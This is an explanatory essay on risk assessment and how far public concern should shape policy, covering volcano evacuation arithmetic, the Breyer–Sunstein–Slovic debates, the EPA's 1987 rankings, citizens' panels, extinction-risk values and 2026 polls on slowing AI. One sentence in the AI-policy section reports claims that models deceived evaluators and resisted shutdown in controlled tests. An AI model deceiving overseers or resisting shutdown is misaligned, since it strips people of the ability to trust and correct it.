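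Behaviour is usually the hardest part to assess, because intentions are an unreliable guide to action. Webb and Sheeran (2006) combined 47 experiments that had succeeded in changing people's intentions, and found that behaviour changed only about half as much. Surveys of intentions can overestimate or underestimate how many people will act. In autumn 2009, 40% of American adults said in a Harvard poll that they were "absolutely certain" to get the swine flu vaccine, but only about a quarter got it, partly because supplies were short at first. In September 2020, 51% told the Pew Research Center they would probably or definitely take a Covid-19 vaccine, but by the following August 73% said they had received at least one dose. By then, people had seen others take the vaccine safely, and some employers required it.

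No single correction would have made both polls accurate. Where possible, an assessor should start with what people did in the most similar past event and use a poll to adjust for differences. Good poll questions describe a specific situation and ask about practical obstacles. For example, "Would you leave within a day if police told you to, and where would you go?" is more useful than "How worried are you about the volcano?"

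The town below a volcano again serves as an example. It has 20,000 residents, and the figures are invented. There is a 2% chance of an eruption this month, which would kill 20% of the people still in town. If officials order an evacuation, 75% of residents will leave. Without an order, 10% will leave. For every 1,000 people who leave, one dies because of the move. An order would also prompt 5,000 people in nearby villages to leave, although they are in no danger.

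| Expected deaths | Evacuation order | No order |
|---|---|---|
| Residents killed by the eruption | 20 | 72 |
| Residents killed by moving | 15 | 2 |
| Villagers killed by moving | 5 | 0 |
| Total | 40 | 74 |

The order prevents about 34 deaths on balance. If the poll was too optimistic and only half of the residents leave, the total with an order rises to 55, which is still fewer than with no order. But if the chance of an eruption is only 0.5%, the order leads to 25 expected deaths and doing nothing leads to 20. Expected deaths are the same for both options when the chance of an eruption is about 0.7%.

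Separate lines also show what officials could improve. Telling the villagers clearly that they are safe could prevent up to five deaths. Better care for frail evacuees could help even more. If it halved the death rate from moving, a false alarm would kill fewer people, and an evacuation order would be worth giving at an eruption risk of about 0.35% instead of 0.7%.

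## Deciding how far public concern should shape the response

In the town below the volcano, an evacuation order saves lives on balance once the chance of an eruption passes about 0.7%. That threshold is based only on deaths. A farmer who would lose her herd might want to wait until the chance reached 5%, while a parent of small children might want to leave at 0.1%. Both can accept the officials' estimate of the chance of an eruption and still disagree about how much risk is acceptable.

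A poll is poor evidence of how likely an eruption is, but it can show what residents want to protect. Whether officials should act on that depends on values and on who has the authority to decide. Lawyers, engineers, psychologists and philosophers have argued about this for decades, mostly in relation to pollution and nuclear power.

### The case for insulating decisions from fear

Stephen Breyer, then a federal judge and later a US Supreme Court justice, argued in *Breaking the Vicious Circle* (1993) that alarmed voters push Congress into strict laws, and that regulators then spend huge sums removing the last traces of small risks. One of his examples was a toxic waste site in New Hampshire, from a case in his own court. The site was already clean enough for a child to eat small amounts of soil there on 70 days a year. The last part of the clean-up would have cost $9.3 million and raised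 that to 245 days, but the site was a swamp where no children played. Breyer wanted a small group of career officials, shielded from politics, with the power to shift effort from one hazard to another.

In *Probability Neglect* (2002), Cass Sunstein offered the psychological explanation that frightened people largely ignore how unlikely the outcome is. He cites an experiment by Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001), in which the typical participant would pay $1 to avoid a 1% chance of losing $20 and $18 to avoid a 99% chance. When the threat was a painful electric shock, the prices were $7 and $10, so making the shock 99 times more likely raised the price by less than half.

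Public alarm can also grow a great deal without any new evidence about the hazard. In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999), Kuran and Sunstein describe how people judge a danger by how easily examples come to mind, so each worried person who speaks up makes the danger seem more real to everyone else. Some people join in because they assume that others know something, and some because doubting the danger would look callous.

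David Okrent, an engineer who worked on nuclear reactor safety, stressed that money for reducing risk is limited, so a government that spends it where people are most worried will let others die whom it could have saved. In *The Opportunity Costs of Haphazard Social Investments in Life-Saving*, Tengs and Graham (1996) examined 185 life-saving measures in the United States and estimated that the money spent on them could save about 60,000 more lives a year if it were spent where it did the most good.

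That figure shows waste, but not that public fear caused it. Lobbying, separate budgets and ignorance of costs could all produce the same pattern. Heinzerling and Ackerman, critics of this research, also pointed out that many of the expensive environmental rules in the sample had never taken effect. Okrent's argument needs evidence that governments spend according to public concern, and the Environmental Protection Agency's 1987 rankings provide some.

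### What death tolls leave out

Suppose one hazard kills 50 anonymous people a year across the country, and another has a one in ten chance of wiping out a neighbourhood of 5,000 people within a decade. Each causes an expected 50 deaths a year. In *Car Crashes and Mass Extinction Events*, the risk communication consultant Sandman (2016) repeats this example from an article he wrote in 1987, where he judged that people would probably accept the first hazard and certainly reject the second. He uses "outrage" to mean whatever makes a hazard upsetting apart from the harm it is likely to do.

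Paul Slovic's surveys of dread and unfamiliarity showed how widely people's ratings of risk depart from death rates. But he argued in *Perception of Risk* (1987) that lay people have a broader idea of risk than experts do, and that it includes legitimate concerns that experts' assessments usually omit. People want to know whether those exposed to a hazard agreed to it, share in the benefits and can control it. The psychologist Nick Pidgeon, who debated Okrent in print in 1998, likewise argued that risk managers in a democracy need to know these values as well as the expected deaths.

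Some of the features that upset people are much better reasons for action than others. A factory owner who exposes the neighbours to a one in 10,000 chance of death without asking them has wronged them, even though a climber can accept the same chance without wronging anyone. But Sandman's list of outrage factors also includes whether a hazard is exotic or memorable, and it is hard to see why preventing a memorable death should be worth more money than preventing a forgettable one. A poll that measures only how worried people are can't distinguish worry about consent from worry caused by a vivid news story.

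A lack of concern is just as ambiguous. Sandman suggests several reasons why people do little about extinction, none of which amounts to agreeing to run the risk. They may find the prospect too frightening to think about, feel that nothing they do would help or that it isn't their responsibility, or round an extremely small chance down to zero.

The philosopher Kristin Shrader-Frechette argued in *Risk and Rationality* (1991) that experts' own assessments contain value choices. Slovic's example of American coal mining shows how this happens. Between 1950 and 1970, accidental deaths per million tons of coal fell, while deaths per thousand miners rose. An analyst who reports that mining became safer has chosen to measure deaths per ton rather than per miner.

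When evidence is thin, analysts must also choose which error to guard against, because guarding against false alarms means missing more real dangers. Shrader-Frechette observed that scientists tend to guard against false alarms, although people living near a hazard would often rather they guarded against missed dangers.

Value-laden assumptions can even be treated as estimates. Sandman recounts how the British government's *Stern Review* on climate change assumed a 0.1% yearly chance of human extinction when deciding how much weight to give harm to future generations. In 2016 the Global Priorities Project, a research group, presented this modelling assumption as an estimate and calculated from it that the average person was over five times as likely to die in an extinction event as in a road accident. *The Atlantic* based an article on the comparison before the group published a correction.

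Shrader-Frechette's argument doesn't make every estimate a matter of taste. Anyone can check how many miners died, and an analyst who publishes both deaths per ton and deaths per miner lets others choose between them. Her argument is harder to rebut when a model's assumptions would take months to find.

### Whether concern survives better information

Kahan, Slovic and colleagues replied to Sunstein in *Fear of Democracy* (2006), arguing that people fear what threatens their idea of a good society. People who prize equality and distrust industry tend to see pollution as dangerous, while those who prize individual freedom tend to see more danger in gun control. If so, officials who dismiss a fear as a miscalculation may be overruling a value without noticing. Sunstein answered in *Misfearing* (2006) that a person's values may explain a false belief without making it true, and that a democracy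 should respond to people's values but not to their factual mistakes.

If people's beliefs about a hazard follow from their politics, those beliefs provide almost no evidence about the hazard, but they are still good evidence of what people value.

The dispute depends partly on what happens when people learn more. Sunstein's account suggests that a mistaken fear should fade, while Kahan's suggests that people will fit the new facts to their existing outlook. In an experiment Kahan published in 2009, Americans with opposing outlooks held similar views of nanotechnology until they read a short, balanced description of its risks and benefits, and then they disagreed. In another study, of 1,540 American adults, those with the most scientific knowledge and skill with numbers were the most divided about climate change rather than the most worried about it.

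People don't learn much from reading a paragraph alone, though. In 2017 the South Korean government asked a panel of 471 citizens whether to finish two partly built nuclear reactors. The members studied the question for about a month and then met for three days with experts from both sides.

| View of the two reactors | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Finish them | 36.6% | 59.5% |
| Abandon them | 27.6% | 40.5% |
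| Undecided | 35.8% | None |

Opposition to the reactors grew as people learned more, but support grew faster, and the government resumed construction. A majority of the panel, 53.2%, also wanted the country to rely less on nuclear power in future. Concern about nuclear power therefore remained after a month of study, though it didn't persuade most members to abandon reactors already under construction. One panel can't establish a general rule, and the money already spent may have swayed some votes. Still, the panel's result is a much better guide to what Koreans would want after considering the question than the first poll, in which more than a third had no opinion.

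### The 1987 rankings

In the mid-1980s the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) asked about 75 of its managers and specialists to compare 31 environmental problems. They considered cancer, other illnesses, damage to nature and damage to things such as crops and buildings. *Unfinished Business* (1987) reports their conclusions, and compares them with opinion polls and with the agency's own priorities. Some of the widest differences were these:

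| Problem | EPA staff's view of the risk | Public concern |
|---|---|---|
| Radon and other indoor air pollution | High | Low |
| Chemicals in consumer products | High | Low |
| Global warming | High | Low |
| Hazardous waste sites | Medium or low | High |

The staff found that the agency's priorities matched public opinion better than they matched the estimated risks. Okrent's argument depends on this link, which is only a correlation. Congress had told the agency to clean up waste sites, and years of official attention to them may have made people more worried.

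The staff's rankings don't show that the public had the wrong priorities. The staff deliberately left out whether a risk was voluntary and whether it was fair, both of which Slovic thinks people care about. They also ranked the risk that remained under existing controls, so a waste site could rank low because the agency was already spending heavily on it. It might have ranked higher if that work had stopped. The rankings also depended largely on professional judgement, because data on many of the problems were poor.

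Following public concern is harder to defend in the case of radon, a natural radioactive gas that seeps into houses from the ground. The EPA then estimated that it caused 5,000 to 20,000 lung cancer deaths a year, but there was little public anger because no company had put it there. A response that matched this low concern would have left families who had never heard of radon breathing it without their consent. Respect for consent and the number of deaths both favoured telling people about radon and helping them test their homes.

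Hazardous waste is different, because one can accept the staff's estimates and still think the sites deserve extra effort. A company may have dumped the waste without asking the people nearby, who may have had no share of the profit. How much extra effort the sites deserve is an open question, but spending $9.3 million on a swamp where there are no children is hard to defend on grounds of fairness or health.

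### Dividing the work between experts and the public

*Understanding Risk* (1996), a report by a committee of the US National Research Council, proposed that risk assessment alternate between analysis and deliberation. In analysis, experts use systematic methods to answer factual questions. In deliberation, officials, scientists and the people affected discuss which questions need answers and what the answers mean for the decision. The older practice was for scientists to finish an assessment and then explain it to the public.

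At a first meeting about the New Hampshire site, people could have described how they used the land and what they feared. Analysts would then have estimated the exposure of hunters or neighbours instead of hypothetical children. At a second meeting, participants could have compared the last $9.3 million of cleaning with other uses of the money, and asked the analysts for any important figure that was missing. These meetings are partly meant to keep scientists from studying the wrong question.

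The Research Council returned to the subject in 2008 and concluded that well-run public participation usually improves both decisions and people's acceptance of them. But much of the evidence comes from case studies, and agencies may involve the public where they already expect agreement. People with time, money or a grievance are more likely to come to meetings. Choosing participants by lot, as Korea did, reduces that bias.

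The International Risk Governance Council's *Risk Governance* (2005) recommends a separate concern assessment alongside the ordinary risk assessment. Scientists estimate how likely the harm is and how bad it would be, while social scientists investigate what people fear or hope for, why, and how they may react. Decision-makers then use both to judge whether the risk is acceptable as it stands, tolerable if they reduce it, or intolerable.

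The framework has no formula for weighing people's concerns against deaths. This is sensible, because a fixed weight would only hide a value choice inside the method, but it leaves officials free to collect concerns and then ignore them. They can guard against this by publishing which concerns changed the decision and why others didn't. They also need to keep predictions of how people will behave separate from statements of what people value. For example, if residents are likely to block the road to a waste site, officials may only need another road, but that won't help if the residents think the choice of site is unfair.

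### Whose values count in extinction risk

These designs were developed for hazards that threaten a town or a country, where officials can find the people affected. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) argue that the study of human extinction concerns everyone but rests on the moral views of a small minority. They call the dominant outlook "techno-utopian" and trace it to three ideas: that there is value in moving beyond present human nature (transhumanism), that we should aim for the largest possible sum of well-being (total utilitarianism), and that the best choices are often those with the best effects on the very distant future (strong longtermism).

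Cremer and Kemp's objection matters to anyone who uses the field's estimates, because the definitions behind them already contain value judgements. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined existential risk to include a permanent failure to reach technological maturity. By that definition, if humanity lived sustainably and fairly for a billion years without major technical progress, it would have suffered an existential catastrophe, just as if a nuclear war had killed everyone. Cremer and Kemp doubt that many people would group these two outcomes together. Toby Ord's estimates also include any permanent loss of humanity's potential, so someone who prefers the sustainable future can't treat them as probabilities of what they would consider a disaster.

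Cremer and Kemp cite a survey in which only 23.6% of philosophers favoured consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. They accept that an unpopular view may be correct, but object to relying on it alone to decide what counts as a catastrophe and what governments should do. They want researchers to separate the study of how catastrophes happen from the ethics of extinction, to recruit people with more varied views, and to put policy proposals through democratic deliberation.

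One objection is that the case for preventing extinction doesn't depend on any of the three ideas. Shulman and Thornley (2023) argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which counts only people now alive, already justifies spending far more than governments do. A measure that cut the chance of extinction by one in 10,000 would save about 34,000 Americans in expectation. At $10 million per life, that is worth $340 billion to the United States alone. This weakens the charge that concern about extinction is a minority interest. It also supports Cremer and Kemp's wish to separate the risk from the philosophy.

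Another difficulty is that most of the people with something at stake may not have been born. Only the living can vote, and they may care too little about their descendants. But future people haven't chosen the philosophers who speak for them either, and a citizens' panel could also hear someone argue on their behalf. A more practical problem is that a public meeting about engineered pandemics could spread information that helps someone cause one. Democracies also aren't reliably cautious, since several built nuclear arsenals.

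It may also be hard to discover what the public values. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, asked people to compare no catastrophe, one that kills 80% of humanity and one that kills everyone. Only about a quarter thought that going from 80% dead to everyone dead was worse than going from no deaths to 80%. Among people told that humanity, if it survived, would have a very long and excellent future, about three-quarters thought so. The result of a quick poll would therefore depend on its wording, much as it does in polls on the probability of extinction.

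That is a reason for slower deliberation, in which people hear both descriptions before they answer. Researchers can adopt Cremer and Kemp's separation without waiting for that deliberation. They can publish separate figures for deaths, the collapse of society and lost potential, so that readers who reject the last figure can still use the other two.

### Polls on slowing AI development

By autumn 2026, the pace of AI development had become a political question in the United States. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports an October poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, in which 64% of adults thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it was too slow. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important that the government keep AI under human control, and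 about as many wanted it to protect workers. In a September poll described in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

People who say AI is moving too fast may be thinking of different things. Ortutay and Sanders quote a truck driver in Minnesota whose main worry is losing his job to self-driving lorries. In the forecasting panel's spring survey, the public thought a major AI accident or attack by 2050 was less likely than experts did. The panel and the poll used different samples, but together they suggest that many Americans may want a slower pace without expecting a disaster.

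Respondents to the "too fast" question also didn't have to consider what a slowdown would sacrifice. AIPI's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), from a think tank that polls voters about AI, summarises the arguments on both sides. Opponents of early rules say that they would forfeit gains and lose ground to China. Supporters reply that models have already deceived evaluators and resisted shutdown in controlled tests. In the Associated Press poll, about half of adults rated technological innovation as highly important and slightly fewer said the same of competing with China, but the results don't show whether they would accept a slowdown that set back either one.

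### What the AI researchers want

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers in a survey favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems. This was evidently the survey by the online publication Cybernews, which questioned 103 researchers from 1 to 9 October. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news report, 39.2% wanted to slow development, 15.7% to suspend it temporarily and 25.5% to keep the current pace.

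The percentages fit 102 answers, with 40 people for slowing and 16 for suspending, or 54.9% combined. Even if Cybernews had drawn its respondents at random from all AI researchers, the margin of error would be about 10 percentage points either way, so the true share could be below half. "Stopping" is also a strong word for a temporary suspension. Playtech cautions that the results aren't a consensus of the field.

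Respondents differed on the greatest danger of the next ten years. Human misuse of AI was named by 37.9%, effects such as concentrated power and economic disruption by 28.2%, and systems that pursue goals their designers didn't intend by 20.4%. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*, a French account of the same survey, adds that more than four in ten put the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 10% or more, while nearly half expected AI to be good for humanity overall. A person can believe both, and would have reason to want AI developed later and more carefully.

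A much larger but older survey found less concern. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analysed responses from the summer of 2024 by 4,260 researchers, about 4% of those emailed. Only 9% thought that AI's risks outweighed its benefits, compared with 28% of the British public in a 2023 poll. But when choosing from a list of possible harms, both groups put disinformation, the use of data without consent and cybercrime at the top.

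O'Donovan and colleagues found that 3% of survey respondents named existential risk as their greatest worry and another 4% named alignment and control. They conclude that policymakers should concentrate on harms that already concern the public instead of speculating about future ones. The counts alone don't support that conclusion, because someone's greatest worry may be a common harm even if they think a rarer one deserves more money. Deciding which harm to prioritise also requires judging how much worse the rarer one would be.

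Tech Brew (2025), apparently using the same survey, reported that 40% of researchers opposed developing AI as quickly as possible and 29% supported it. The change from 40% in 2024 to 55% in 2026 does not show growing alarm, because someone can oppose the greatest possible speed without wanting developers to slow down, and Cybernews asked far fewer people.

### Knowledge of a hazard and authority over it

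Suppose every AI researcher favoured a slowdown. Governments would have good reason to ask why, but the researchers' knowledge still wouldn't give them the right to decide. The calculation used for protecting the power grid shows where their knowledge runs out. A measure is worth taking if

p > C / (r × L),

where p is the chance of the catastrophe, r is the share of that chance that the measure would remove, C is what the measure costs and L is the loss if the catastrophe happens. The cost includes anything people value, such as delayed medical treatments or lost freedom.

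Suppose two researchers both put p at 5% and expect a slowdown to halve it. One considers the catastrophe 20 times as bad as the slowdown, so her threshold for p is 10% and she opposes the slowdown. The other considers the catastrophe 200 times as bad, so his threshold is 1% and he supports the slowdown. They agree on every technical question. Their training may help them estimate p, r and some of the costs, but it doesn't qualify them to decide for everyone else how many delayed cures are worth a smaller chance of disaster.

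Researchers' views on r can be decisive, and officials can't learn r from a poll of the public. Fortune (2026) quotes a letter in which employees of AI companies wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop these tools. If they are right, a slowdown announced now would remove little of the risk, even if the public wants one.

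Consent matters as well, because the people who make the decisions aren't the ones most exposed to the results. MIT Sloan reports that the experts in the 2025 Delphi study gave AI developers and governments the most responsibility for reducing the risks, but expected users and the general public to suffer most of the harm with little power to prevent it. Researchers may also have careers and investments that depend on the pace of AI development. This is a reason not to let them decide alone what chance of disaster other people should accept, though it doesn't make their estimates false.

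A majority in one country also has only a limited claim to decide. An AI catastrophe would affect people who can't vote in American elections, and 64% of Americans can't consent for the other 36%. Polls also have no procedure for weighing objections. Elected governments have a better claim than pollsters or researchers because they have to choose between competing aims and voters can remove them, although giving other countries a say would require treaties.

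For AI, a government could ask researchers to estimate the chance of catastrophe at the current pace and under one specific slowdown, along with how long the slowdown would likely delay useful products. A citizens' panel chosen by lot could then consider what chance of catastrophe would be worth accepting for those products. Some researchers may support a slowdown because they know something alarming, but their estimates should already reflect that knowledge, so treating their policy preference as further evidence would count it twice. If a new safeguard later reduced the estimated risk, the government could compare the new figure with the panel's answer and relax the rules without asking the researchers which policy they prefer.
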